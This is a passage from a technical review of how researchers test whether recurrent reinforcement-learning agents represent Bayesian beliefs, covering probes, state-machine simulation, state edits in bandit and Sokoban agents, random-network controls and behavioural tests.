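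Even when all the assumptions hold, the argument determines only the network's outputs. The network's state must be a sufficient statistic for those outputs, but Ortega and colleagues point out that the training objective doesn't force it to be a minimal one, which would merge all histories that can be merged without changing the outputs. Networks trained from different random weights may therefore learn different state machines. For illustration, they plot the memory of a 20-cell LSTM trained on sequences of ten tosses. Its states form a lattice much like the ideal one, in which heads-tails and tails-heads lead to the same point.

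### Comparing agents as state machines

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, replaced this visual comparison with a measurement. They used ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, each 20 steps long. The prediction tasks involved coin tosses, variables with three possible values, and draws from normal or exponential distributions, always with an unknown parameter. In the bandit tasks, the agent chose between two arms with independent payoffs. The LSTMs had 32 units for prediction and 256 for bandits, so their states, which include both hidden and cell values, contained 64 and 512 numbers. An optimal agent needs only two to four numbers for any of these tasks, such as the counts of successes and failures for each arm.

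After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the Bayes-optimal agents. To compare their internal workings, Mikulik and colleagues treated each agent as a state machine, in which every input moves the machine to a new state and produces an output. Machine M simulates machine N if there is a map φ from the states of N to the states of M that satisfies two conditions:

- Transitions: if an input moves N from s to s', the same input moves M from φ(s) to φ(s').
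- Outputs: for every input, M in state φ(s) gives the same output as N in state s.

Two machines count as computationally equivalent if each can simulate the other. Simulation can work in only one direction. For example, a machine that only counts heads and tails can simulate one that records every toss, using a map that sends both heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads to "two heads, one tail". The recorder can't simulate the counter, because the map would have to send "two heads, one tail" to two different records.

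A network with continuous activity will never match exactly, so Mikulik and colleagues learned the map from data. They gave both agents the same inputs and reduced the network's state to its main directions of variation, keeping as many directions as the optimal summary has numbers. They then fitted a small neural network on 500 episodes to predict the second agent's state from the first's, and tested it on 500 more. The state dissimilarity, D_s, is the mean squared error of this prediction. To measure the output dissimilarity, D_o, they put the second agent into the predicted state and compared its output with the first agent's.

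The map from the network to the Bayesian agent is a non-linear probe, and D_s is the probe's error. D_o tests whether the decoded state is good enough to reproduce the network's behaviour. The map from the Bayesian agent to the network tests whether the belief determines the network state, which a probe does not test.

The Bayes-optimal agents simulated the trained networks with almost negligible dissimilarities. The reverse often failed. Networks placed in the states predicted from the Bayesian agent did not reliably give the right output. Mikulik and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the networks had not learned to merge all equivalent histories. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads put the Bayesian agent in the same state but may put the network in two different ones.

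This would explain the wrong outputs. Since the map can make only one prediction for both sequences, it minimises its squared error by predicting the average of the two network states. The network may never enter this average state on its own, in which case training has not prepared it to respond correctly there. Training also doesn't push the two states to merge if the network already gives the right output from both.

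The method may also contribute to the failure. Mikulik and colleagues kept directions of variation that account for between 88% and 97% of the variance in the trained networks' states. When they put a network into a predicted state, they set the remaining activity to its average value. If the network's output depends on some of that activity, the simulation can fail even if the network merges the right histories.

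Comparing network states directly, without a fitted map, would avoid this problem. Experimenters could give the network the same tosses in different orders, then continue every sequence with the same further tosses. If the outputs agree from then on, any remaining difference between the states is a memory of the order that plays no part in the inference. A state can include this memory and still contain the right belief about the coin, so a failed simulation in this direction may mean only that the state contains more than the belief.

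### When the order of the evidence matters

In all 14 tasks, the unknown parameter stays the same throughout the episode, so the order of the evidence never matters. Order does matter in Kuo and colleagues' version of the Tiger problem, where the tiger changes doors with probability 0.1 at each step. Suppose the sounds are right 80% of the time. After left-right-left, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.75, but after right-left-left it is 0.84, because recent sounds are more informative. If the tiger never moves, the probability is 0.80 in both cases. A network that stores only the belief should therefore end in the same state after both sequences in the stationary task, but in different states in the dynamic one.

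Kuo and colleagues applied the simulation analysis to agents that act in these and other tasks. Their RL² agent has a recurrent layer of 256 units followed by a bottleneck layer of 4 to 16 units, as does the agent they trained to predict observations and rewards. They took the test histories from the Bayes-optimal agent, whereas in the bandit tasks Mikulik and colleagues had used histories from the trained network.

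A fitted map could predict the belief very accurately from RL²'s recurrent layer. In the Tiger tasks, the mean squared error was 0.0003 or less. Predicting the network's activity from the belief was much harder, as these mean squared errors show:

| Task | RL², recurrent layer | RL², bottleneck | Predictive agent, recurrent layer | Predictive agent, bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-armed bandit | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
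| Stationary Tiger, 80% accurate sounds | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 80% | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 70% | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Oracle bandit | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Cart with hidden goal | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The columns are only roughly comparable, because mean squared error depends on how much the activity varies. Still, RL²'s recurrent layer matched the belief poorly even in tasks where the agent's return was close to optimal.

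Kuo and colleagues conclude that predictive training leads to more belief-like representations. This is clearly true of the bottleneck but not of the recurrent layer, where the error was higher than RL²'s in the two-armed bandit and the stationary Tiger problem. The recurrent layer carries information from one step to the next. It receives observations, rewards and past actions, but not the bottleneck's output. The predictive agent therefore computes a compact belief at every step, but its memory also contains much other information.

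Some of that other content may be useful. The trials have a fixed length, so a network can estimate future reward better if it tracks how many steps are left. The belief about the tiger's location does not include the number of steps left, so a network that stored this number would score worse in the comparison.

### What the network does when nothing happens

Hennig and colleagues instead examined how the network's activity changes without new observations. They trained GRUs on two tasks modelled on an experiment with mice, in which an odour signals a drop of liquid. The networks only predict value, the discounted sum of future rewards, and their outputs do not affect what happens next.

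Each time step represents 200 milliseconds. After a ten-step wait, an odour arrives with probability 1/8 per step, and the reward follows 6 to 14 steps later. The reward always comes in Task 1, but in Task 2 it fails to come in 10% of trials, without any signal. The environment has 25 states, which specify whether the next event is an odour or a reward and how much time has passed. In Task 2, the probability that a reward is on its way is 0.90 just after the odour. By Bayes' rule, it falls to 0.79 after ten steps without a reward and to 0 after fourteen.

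Hennig and colleagues trained 12 networks with 50 units for each task and compared them with a "Belief model", which computes the exact belief and learns to estimate value from it. The networks and the model produced almost identical reward prediction errors, the differences between expected and actual outcomes that drive learning. A linear probe of the trained networks explained 0.61 of the variance of the beliefs in Task 1 and 0.67 in Task 2, compared with 0.38 and 0.41 before training. Learning to output a single number had therefore increased the information the networks carried about a belief with 25 entries.

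A fixed point is a state that does not change as long as nothing happens. Once the minimum wait is over, the belief that the next event will be an odour is a fixed point, because the odour is equally likely at every further step and its absence gives no reason to change the belief. The belief that a reward is coming is not a fixed point in Task 2, because it must be abandoned if no reward has come after 14 steps. In Task 1 the reward always comes, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe if it did not, and a second fixed point is possible.

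Hennig and colleagues looked for each network's fixed points by starting it from 20 states that had followed an odour or a reward and giving it empty inputs until its activity stopped changing. All but two networks had a single fixed point, which corresponded to waiting for an odour. The other two, both trained on Task 1, also had one that corresponded to waiting for a reward. These numbers of fixed points agree with the exact beliefs but are weak evidence, because random networks in the same study also settled at a fixed point.

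The time a network takes to settle is more informative. Hennig and colleagues define a network's odour memory as the number of steps its activity takes to return to the fixed point after an odour, if nothing else happens. Its reward memory is the same count after a reward. In Task 2, the exact belief returns to its fixed point about 15 steps after an odour, when a reward is no longer possible, but only about 10 steps after a reward, when the minimum wait ends. Odour memory should therefore be longer than reward memory. It was longer in every trained network in both tasks, but not in the untrained ones. Every network trained on Task 1 also had a longer odour memory than every network trained on Task 2, as expected if nothing in Task 1 trained them to return to the fixed point without a reward.

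This measure captures how long the network's response lasts, but not how confident it is. Two timers, one running for 15 steps after an odour and the other for 10 steps after a reward, would pass the test without representing the 10% chance of a missing reward. In one Task 2 network that Hennig and colleagues plot, the activity did move gradually towards the fixed point while the reward was still possible. A stricter test would compare the pace of this movement with the belief's fall from 0.90 to 0.79 and then to 0.

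### Two units are enough to predict value

Hennig and colleagues also varied the size of the networks from 2 to 100 units. In Task 2, two units were enough to match the Belief model's prediction errors, but a linear probe recovered the belief much less accurately from these networks than from larger ones. They conclude that a network can estimate value without a belief-like representation.

The probe score is low partly because the probe is linear and has only two inputs. A linear map from two numbers can only produce points on a plane in the 25-dimensional space of beliefs, so it can't follow beliefs that vary in many directions. But the exact belief in this task depends only on which event came last and how long ago it was, and two numbers could encode both in a non-linear form that a linear probe would miss. On the memory measure, trained networks of all sizes, including those with two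 units, had belief-like dynamics.

In another of their tasks, the networks' activity resembles the exact belief only for a limited time. Rewards are either small or large for blocks of five trials, and no signal indicates which kind of block it is. Once a reward has revealed the size, the exact belief stays the same until the next reward, however long that takes. The trained networks seemed to have two resting states, one for each reward size, which remained distinct for at least 65 steps, the longest wait in the training data. But after a long enough time without input, the activity always returned to the same one. The networks thus retained the reward size for as long as training had required but not indefinitely, much like the maze agent of Duan and colleagues.

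### Why a random network can pass a probe test

A linear probe could explain about 40% of the variance of the beliefs from the activity of Hennig and colleagues' networks even before the networks were trained. A recurrent network with random weights mixes each input into the activity left by earlier ones, so different histories usually lead to different states. If the network is large enough, its activity combines past inputs in so many ways that a fitted read-out can match almost any target. Engineers exploit this in reservoir computing, where the recurrent weights stay random and only the read-out is trained. Mikulik and colleagues call its influence on their results a "reservoir effect".

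Hennig and colleagues trained only the value read-out of GRUs, leaving the random recurrent weights fixed. With suitably scaled weights, these networks estimated value nearly as well as fully trained ones, and a linear probe could recover beliefs from them. Mikulik and colleagues found that in bandit tasks, the Bayesian state was often about as easy to predict from an untrained network as from a trained one. Kuo and colleagues also obtained low errors from untrained recurrent layers.

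An experimenter should therefore fit the same probe to an untrained network. In Hennig and colleagues' tasks, training raised the explained variance by 0.23 and 0.26, and only this increase is evidence of learning. The comparison also depends on the scale of the random weights, which determines how long the network's activity lasts after an input. If the activity fades too quickly in the untrained network, training looks more important than it is. For a fair control, the experimenter would try several scales and use the one from which the belief is easiest to recover.

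The random networks nevertheless had quite different dynamics from a belief. Those that estimated value best took around 200 steps to settle after an odour, compared with 15 for the exact belief. On average, they took just as long after a reward, because how long a random network remembers an event depends on its weights and not on what the event means in the task. Only training on the task made the two durations differ in the right direction.

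### Recurrent agents that act

These results come from networks that only predict, and Hennig and colleagues caution that the results may differ for networks that also act. An agent's policy determines which situations it encounters, so the agent may not form accurate beliefs about those it rarely visits.

Since then, Li, Wu and colleagues have analysed the dynamics of agents in mazes and video games in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026). They trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and the newer Mamba architecture in the style of RL². After a few episodes, the network's activity settled into a closed loop that repeated in every episode. When the researchers disturbed either the environment or the network state, the activity soon returned to the loop.

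To measure this stability, Li and colleagues ran pairs of simulations that differed by a tiny disturbance and tracked the distance between them over 1,000 steps. The distance shrank with trained networks and grew with random ones, so a dynamical measure can distinguish trained from untrained networks in acting agents too. But this measure is less specific to beliefs than the one based on odours and rewards. The random networks of Hennig and colleagues also returned to a resting state, so stability can come from the initial weights.

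We would expect a stable loop from an agent that is certain about its task, because its belief about the task no longer changes and each episode repeats the same situations. We would also expect one from an agent that has memorised a route. But some exact beliefs never form a loop. In a bandit whose arms can have any payoff probability, the counts of successes and failures keep growing, so an agent that tracked them exactly would never return to an earlier state.

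Studies of foraging agents have found similar changes from searching to remembering. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), agents first explore and then return to food patches by direct routes, without being given a list of patch locations. The paper attributes this to the dynamics of the recurrent state. As in the mazes of Duan and colleagues, the direct routes are good evidence of memory but not of belief. Sterrett, Gire and Fairhall, in *Recurrent neural networks balance sensory- and memory-guided policies for spatial foraging*, describe agents whose network dynamics switch within an episode from following sensory cues to relying on memory. They report that the agents' representations correlate with belief-state inference. Because of the reservoir effect, this correlation is informative only if it is stronger than in an untrained network.

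Kuo and colleagues come closest to fully comparing acting agents with Bayes' rule, and their results are less favourable than those of Hennig and colleagues. In the two-armed bandit, the activity of RL²'s recurrent layer was hard to predict from the belief both before and after training, although the agent learned to play almost optimally. But a network does worse on this comparison if it stores anything besides the belief, whereas the memory measure only requires the activity to last for the right length of time.

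Experimenters could use the dynamic Tiger problem to test timing in an agent that acts. If listening sometimes produced no sound, the belief would drift back towards 0.5 during the silence, because the tiger might have moved. After one sound from the left, the belief that the tiger is on the left would fall from 0.80 to 0.74, 0.69 and 0.65 over the next three silent steps. If the tiger changed doors with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, the belief would fall to 0.55 after two silent steps. Experimenters could train one group of agents on each version and compare how fast the network activity returns to its resting state. A random network would settle at the same speed in both versions, since its weights don't depend on how often the tiger moves.

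## Does the agent act on the state that a probe finds?

A network's state can contain the exact belief, and change as Bayes' rule requires, without the belief affecting what the agent does. For example, a network playing Alver and Precup's bandit, where one arm always gives a reward and the other never does, could have two units. The first stores d, the number of outcomes in favour of arm 1 minus the number in favour of arm 2. The second stores the arm to pull next, which the network updates by win-stay, lose-shift. If the layer that chooses actions takes input only from the second unit, a probe can recover d perfectly, but the agent would play just as well without it.

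A trained network can contain information that it does not use to choose actions, for at least two reasons. First, even a network with random weights carries traces of past inputs in its activity (the reservoir effect), and training need not remove them. Second, many training algorithms also train the network to estimate future reward. This estimate guides learning but is not used to choose actions, and it can require details of the history that are not needed for choosing them.

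Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations, not causal variables. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives an example from outside recurrent networks. It reports that, in a small grid world, information relevant to the task can remain available inside a language model even when the model acts badly. Editing the model's written reasoning strongly changed which actions it preferred, whereas editing an internal representation that predicted how decisively it would act had much less effect.

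### Editing along the probe's direction

To find out whether an agent uses what a probe decodes, experimenters change the network state during a run. Suppose a linear probe estimates d as the weighted sum d̂ = w·h + c. The experiment then goes as follows:

1. Fit and check the probe as in an ordinary probing experiment.
2. Choose a target value d\*, and work out in advance how an agent that acts on d would behave if d had this value.
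3. During a new trial, replace h with h + w(d\* − d̂)/‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared probe weights. The probe's estimate is now exactly d\*, and no smaller edit would achieve this.
4. Let the agent continue, and compare its actions with the prediction and with its actions after the same history without the edit.
5. Repeat the experiment with edits of the same size in random directions.

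The random edits are necessary because any large disturbance may change what the agent does. With only two arms, an edit that makes the agent choose at random will produce the predicted switch half the time.

In an LSTM, the experimenter should edit both the hidden units and the cell units. The hidden units feed the layer that chooses actions, but the cell units carry much of the memory from one step to the next. An edit to the hidden units alone might change one action and then fade.

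The probe's direction isn't always the best one to edit along, because the edit can change other variables too. Suppose one unit holds d + t, where t is the number of pulls so far, and another holds t. A probe recovers d by subtracting the second unit from the first. To lower d by 6, the edit in step 3 subtracts 3 from the first unit and adds 3 to the second. The decoded d falls by 6, but the pull count in the second unit is now too high by 3. To avoid this, the experimenter can average the network state over histories with the current d and over histories with the target d, all at the same t, and edit by the difference. Here the difference is −6 in the first unit and 0 in the second.

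### Why swapping the whole state proves little

Copying the entire network state from one run to another does not show what that state represents. Suppose the agent has seen (5, 1) in run A and (2, 4) in run B, and the experimenter replaces its network state in run A with the one from run B. The agent will switch from arm 1 to arm 2, and every later choice will also be what it would have been in run B, given the same inputs. This must happen because the next network state and the next action depend only on the current network state and the inputs. The choices would match in the same way if the state were a verbatim record, a pair of counts or a bare code for an action, or if the network were untrained.

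Li and colleagues tried both kinds of edit on a GRU agent in mazes. Starting with an empty memory, the agent typically needed about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on a route. It typically needed about 50 when they started it with a network state from a run in which it had already settled. Swapping the full state, as they did here, reveals little about the format of the information in it.

Li and colleagues' partial edits are more informative. They looked for the directions in the network state that correlated best with the shape and position of the agent's path. When they kept only these directions from the settled state and filled the rest with random values, the agent still needed about 50 steps. When they randomised these directions and kept the rest, it needed about 250 again. The information the agent uses to skip the search is therefore in the part of the state that correlates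 with its path. This part could equally well hold a belief about where the goal is or a memorised route.

Partial edits can distinguish formats because they combine parts of states produced by different histories. A full swap puts the network in a state that a real history produced, and the network behaves as it would after that history. After a partial edit, the edited part of the state may conflict with the rest, so the network's behaviour depends on which parts it uses and how.

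### Setting the evidence to −2

In the dependent bandit, a partial edit can distinguish an agent that stores evidence from one that stores only its next action. Suppose the agent has seen counts of (5, 1), so d is 4 and it is pulling arm 1. The experimenter changes the decoded d to −2 but leaves the number of outcomes at six, as if the counts were (2, 4). An agent that acts on d should switch to arm 2 immediately.

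The experimenter then makes arm 2 fail on every pull. Each failure is evidence for arm 1 and raises d by one, from −2 to −1, then 0, then +1. The agent should therefore need three contrary outcomes before it prefers arm 1 again, with a tie after the second. (If it chooses arm 1 during the tie, a reward there counts as the third contrary outcome.)

The alternative is an agent whose network state contains only a code for "arm 1" or "arm 2", which flips after every failure. A probe for d will partly detect this code, because a negative d and "arm 2" usually occur together. Pushing the probe's estimate down to −2 may flip the code, in which case this agent will also switch to arm 2. But it will switch back after a single failure.

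| Contrary outcomes since the edit | d | Agent that stores d | Agent that stores only an arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | arm 2 | arm 2 |
| 1 | −1 | arm 2 | arm 1 |
| 2 | 0 | either | arm 1 |
| 3 | +1 | arm 1 | arm 1 |

The test is stronger if the experimenter varies the size of the edit. Setting d to −1, −2, −3 or −4 should produce a preference for arm 1 after two, three, four or five contrary outcomes. An agent that keeps a running average, moving 30% of the way towards each new outcome, can't show this pattern. Even from the lowest possible average of −1, two contrary outcomes raise it to −0.40 and then to 0.02, so it never needs more than two. An agent that plays win-stay, lose-shift directly from its inputs would not react to the edit, because the edit doesn't change its last action or reward.

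The count of contrary outcomes cannot distinguish two remaining formats from d. One is the full belief, which also depends on how many outcomes the agent has seen. To test for it, the experimenter can bring back the third arm that pays with probability 0.6 and raise the decoded number of outcomes from 4 to 24 while holding d at 2. This changes (3, 1) to (13, 11). Only an agent that acts on the full belief should then switch from arm 1 to the third arm.

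The other is a verbatim record, in which each outcome has its own unit and the action layer adds up the units. After (5, 1), five units are at +1 and one is at −1. Editing along the probe's direction lowers each unit by 1, which leaves five units at 0 and one at −2. No real outcome produces these values, but they add up to −2, so the agent will switch and then need three contrary outcomes to switch back. To detect such a record, the experimenter has to compare histories that differ only in order.

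### Edited plans in Sokoban

The most thorough edits of recurrent reinforcement learners have been on agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. These agents have a convolutional LSTM whose state is laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. The network runs its computation three times before each move.

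Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, fitted linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never". Together, the decoded directions usually formed connected paths that resembled a plan.

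They then built levels with a short route and a long route to the same result. To make the agent take the long one, they added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and its direction for the appropriate move to the first square of the long route. They repeated the short-route edit at every step. The agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of 200 levels, depending on which of the network's three layers they edited. In levels where it had to push a box along the long route, the edits worked in 56% to 81%.

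Random edits of similar size made the agent walk the long route in 28% to 34% of levels on average. But results varied so much between the five random directions that at least one must have worked in more than half of the levels. An experimenter who tried only one random direction could easily have overestimated or underestimated the effect of the probe's direction.

The probes of the Sokoban agent decode its plan rather than its belief about the situation. The agent sees the whole board and its moves have predictable results, so its exact belief about the environment is always certain. Still, the edits by Bush and colleagues show that a linear probe can find something that a recurrent reinforcement learner acts on, and that editing it can redirect behaviour over many steps.

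Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, edited a network of the same design as it played ordinary difficult levels. For each of four probes, they measured how well it predicted its target (F1, where 100 is perfect) and how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended. The last column counts an edit as successful if at least one alternative worked, excluding those that would obviously ruin the level.

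| What the probe predicts | F1 | Successful edits, average (%) | Successful edits, best case (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3 | 82.5 |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1 | 20.7 |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5 | 15.1 |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6 | 13.2 |

The probe for the next box is slightly more accurate than the one for the agent's direction, but edits with it have even less effect. An experimenter could not have predicted from the F1 scores alone that edits with one of the four probes would control the agent so much better than edits with the others.

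The low score for the agent's direction seems to conflict with the high success rates of Bush and colleagues. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the group that reported the low score, suggests an explanation. It found that the parts of the network state that hold the agent's own path matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. The group had not restricted its earlier test to such moments, whereas in Bush and colleagues' levels the agent had a long walk before it reached any boxes.

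The later study also edits the network state without fitted probes, because individual channels represent movement in particular directions. Editing the channels for future box movements changed the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, compared with 99% or more for channels that contain only the next action. Since editing the action channels changed the immediate action most reliably, an immediate switch to arm 2 in a bandit would be weak evidence that the experimenter had edited a belief. The number of contrary outcomes needed to reverse the switch is more informative.

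### A memory handed to a second agent

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained LSTM agents to reach a given point in unfamiliar simulated houses. The agents sensed only their own movement, so they were uncertain about their surroundings and could detect a wall only by failing to move forward. They reached the goal in 95% of episodes. When Wijmans and colleagues limited an agent's memory to its most recent observations, performance improved as the memory was lengthened, up to about a thousand steps, so the agent relies on events far in the past.

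To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues gave the first agent's final network state to a second agent, which had to make the same journey. The second agent took shortcuts and left out the first agent's detours. On a scale where 100 means always reaching the goal by the shortest path, it scored 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first agent. This comparison exaggerates the value of the memory because it leaves out the episodes in which the first agent failed. In a fairer comparison, second agents given the trained memory scored 13 points higher than those given an empty memory or one from an untrained network. The trained memory was just as useful for the journey back.

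The second agent learned to use the first agent's memory in its own separate training, so it is a kind of probe that outputs actions instead of estimates. Its success shows that the memory contains usable information about the layout of the house, but not that the first agent used this information to choose its own route. To test that, an experimenter could decode a map from the first agent's memory during an episode, edit the memory so that an open passage appears blocked, and check whether the agent takes another route.

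No published experiment seems to have edited a decoded posterior in a recurrent reinforcement learner and compared the agent's choices with those the new posterior implies. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) comes close. It edits agents that steer hidden automata, with mixed results across training runs, but the history in those tasks determines the environment state exactly, so there is no uncertainty to edit.

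### Edits that produce states the network never visits

An edit can fail even if the agent uses the decoded variable, because training only prepares a network for the states it visits. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that weak edits often had no effect and strong ones could make the agent act at random. They had to search for a suitable strength for each probe. When they stopped editing, the agent usually dropped the imposed plan and formed a better one. They suggest this may have happened because they edited only the current square, so the rest of the network state still contradicted the imposed plan.

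The same could happen in the bandit. If the network stores the evidence in several places and the probe reads only one of them, the others may gradually restore the original value. The agent would then switch to arm 2 but return to arm 1 after fewer than three contrary outcomes, just like an agent that stores only an arm. To check for this, the experimenter can give the agent a reward and a failure on arm 2, which cancel out, before testing it with contrary outcomes. If the edit has lasted, the decoded d is still −2 and the agent still needs three contrary outcomes to return to arm 1. If the decoded d has moved back towards 4, the network has undone the edit.

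The experimenter can compare the edited agent with an unedited one that really has seen (2, 4). The two should make the same choices when they receive the same further outcomes. The experimenter can also measure the distance from the edited network state to the nearest state in ordinary runs, and discard edits for which this distance is much larger than the distances between ordinary states.

Removing information may disturb a network less than inserting it. In the 2025 Sokoban study, Taufeeque and colleagues erased the previous values of selected channels and let the network recompute them from the current observation and the remaining channels. This kept the channels' activity closer to what the network had encountered in training, but prevented them from storing anything from step to step. Erasing the 59 channels that held planned paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, and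 erasing a random 37 of them reduced it by 41.3%, compared with only 10.5% for the 37 channels that did not hold paths. A similar edit to a bandit agent could show whether it depends on a particular group of units to remember the evidence, but not whether it treats their contents as a probability.

### Can a flexible map make any algorithm fit?

The main objection to interventions concerns the map between the network and the algorithm it supposedly implements. A common test is to run the network on two inputs, take the part of its activity thought to hold a certain variable from one run, and insert it into the other. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should match the algorithm's output when the same variable is changed in the same way. To locate the variable, the experimenter first re-encodes the activity with a reversible map, then swaps part of the result and converts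 it back. Most researchers use a linear map, but the test's definition doesn't require one.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction the test is empty. For any network and any algorithm that solves the same task, a map exists that makes the network pass, provided that:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
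- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer, so that no layer loses information about the input;
- for every possible output, each layer has some pattern of activity that produces it;
- the network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps into its layers in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

The proof works because each layer's activity still identifies the input. A sufficiently complex map can in effect recover the input from that activity, compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, and produce a pattern of activity that leads to this answer. The experimenter then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

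Such maps can also be learned in practice, even for networks that do not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible non-linear map, untrained models matched the proposed algorithm perfectly. One model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a sufficiently complex map made it match the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training.

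Sutter and colleagues discuss two replies. The first is to allow only linear maps. These came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, so the match followed the model's real ability much better. But Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't formally justify preferring linear maps, and a network may store a variable in a form that a linear map misses. Even linear maps sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model itself solved the task. The second reply is to test the map on new cases. The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that it will work on other inputs. The match was poor when the test sentences contained names absent from the map's training data.

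The theorem applies to networks without recurrence and algorithms without loops, so it doesn't directly cover an agent whose actions influence its later inputs. A network that keeps a verbatim record of its history meets the theorem's second condition because it loses no information, but a network that stores only d doesn't, because it merges all histories with the same difference. The theorem therefore guarantees a perfect match for the kind of memory that least resembles a belief, and an unrestricted map could make a mere record of pulls and rewards appear to implement Bayesian updating.

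Anyone who claims that an agent implements Bayesian updating should therefore say which map they used and fix it before the test. For the bandit, this could be a linear map from the network state to d and the number of outcomes, fitted on trials of up to ten pulls and tested on longer ones. In a recurrent network, unlike in Sutter and colleagues' networks, the same map can also be required to work at every time step. The edit to d = −2 depends on this, since its effect has to last through three further updates that the network makes without intervention. As with probes, an untrained network should serve as a control, with its own fitted map and the same edits.

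## How much can behaviour alone establish about the internal state?

Probes and edits both require the experimenter to choose a map between the network's activity and a belief. Behavioural tests need no such map, and they also work on agents whose internals nobody can inspect. If an agent with fixed weights responds differently to the same inputs, its network state must have differed, and this is the basis for what behavioural tests can prove.

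### What a difference in behaviour proves

Suppose an agent goes through one of two histories, and the experimenter then feeds it the same observations, actions and rewards in either case. If its action probabilities differ between the two cases at any point, the network must have been in different states at the end of the two histories. The comparison must use probabilities rather than single choices, because an agent that samples its actions may choose differently from the same state. If the agent picks arm 1 in 50 of 100 runs after one history and in 70 of 100 after the other, the difference is about three times its standard error.

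Wang and colleagues tested an agent on a "restless" bandit in which the reward probability p changes quickly in some trials and slowly in others, and only the outcomes indicate which kind of trial it is. When they fitted a standard learning rule to the agent's choices, the estimated learning rate was higher in the fast-changing trials. The same fit to an agent with a constant learning rate gave a constant rate, so the fitting method did not create the difference. The network must therefore carry something that affects how strongly it reacts to new outcomes, which a running average with a fixed rate lacks.

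Together, many comparisons of this kind set a minimum for the network's memory. One example is the dependent bandit in which p can have any value, with ten pulls per trial and an agent that always pulls the arm with more evidence in its favour, tossing a coin if there is a tie. After five pulls there are 1,024 possible histories but only six possible values of d: −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. If d is 5, four outcomes favouring arm 2 bring it down to 1, and the agent still chooses arm 1 on the last pull. If d is 3, the same outcomes bring it to −1, and the agent chooses arm 2. Similar comparisons separate the other values, so the network needs at least six different states after five pulls, or about 2.6 bits.

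One pull later, the agent no longer needs to distinguish d = 4 from d = 6. Only three more outcomes will arrive before the last choice, so it will stay with arm 1 in either case. Computer scientists call two histories Nerode-equivalent if the agent would behave the same way after both, whatever followed. The groups of equivalent histories are the states of the minimal state machine, the smallest machine that behaves as the agent does. Every network with this behaviour must make all the distinctions that the minimal machine makes, but it can also split a group into many states. One can therefore always map the network's states onto the machine's, but the reverse map may not exist. Mikulik and colleagues' simulations also failed in this reverse direction.

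The minimal machine for this agent stores less than the belief state. A richer set of choices, such as one that includes the third arm with a known payoff, can raise this minimum. But no set of choices can establish an upper limit on what the network stores, because it can always store details that never affect its actions.

Behaviour does not reveal the state's format either. Any reversible function g can be applied to every network state h without changing any action probability, as long as the update and the action layer are adjusted to match. The new update undoes g, applies the old update, and then applies g again, while the action layer undoes g before its original computation. A state that holds a probability can therefore be replaced by one that holds log-odds, or by a scrambled code that no linear probe can read.

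### Reward compared with state tracking

Experimenters often report only an agent's total reward, a much cruder measure than its action probabilities after chosen histories. Allchin tested how well reward indicates what an agent tracks. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves between them as it receives symbols. With probability 0.5, the agent chooses the symbol at each step; otherwise, the environment draws one at random. The agent sees every symbol but never the automaton's state, and it receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an "accepting" state.

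In the parity task, for example, the automaton accepts sequences with an even number of 1s. Because the history determines the state exactly, the study tests whether agents track a state, not whether they represent uncertainty.

Because the automaton is known, one can calculate the best achievable success rate. Let V(q, r) be the probability of success from state q with r steps left, c the probability that the agent is in control, and δ(q, a) the state that follows q after symbol a. V(q, 0) is 1 for accepting states and 0 for others, and

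V(q, r) = c maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) averageₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

The best possible success rate in the parity task is 0.75, because an agent that knows the parity always wins if it controls the last symbol and otherwise wins half the time. Allchin divides each agent's success rate by this optimum. Random play succeeds half the time, so it scores 0.5/0.75 = 0.67.

The agent is a GRU with 128 units. A linear probe predicts the automaton's state from the features on which the agent bases its actions. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. As a check, Allchin trained the same kind of network directly to report the state, and it learned to do so perfectly. So when the probe fails on a reinforcement learner, the network could have represented the state, but training did not lead it to. Allchin calls this a perception gap. In a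 planning gap, the probe recovers the state but the agent still earns little reward.

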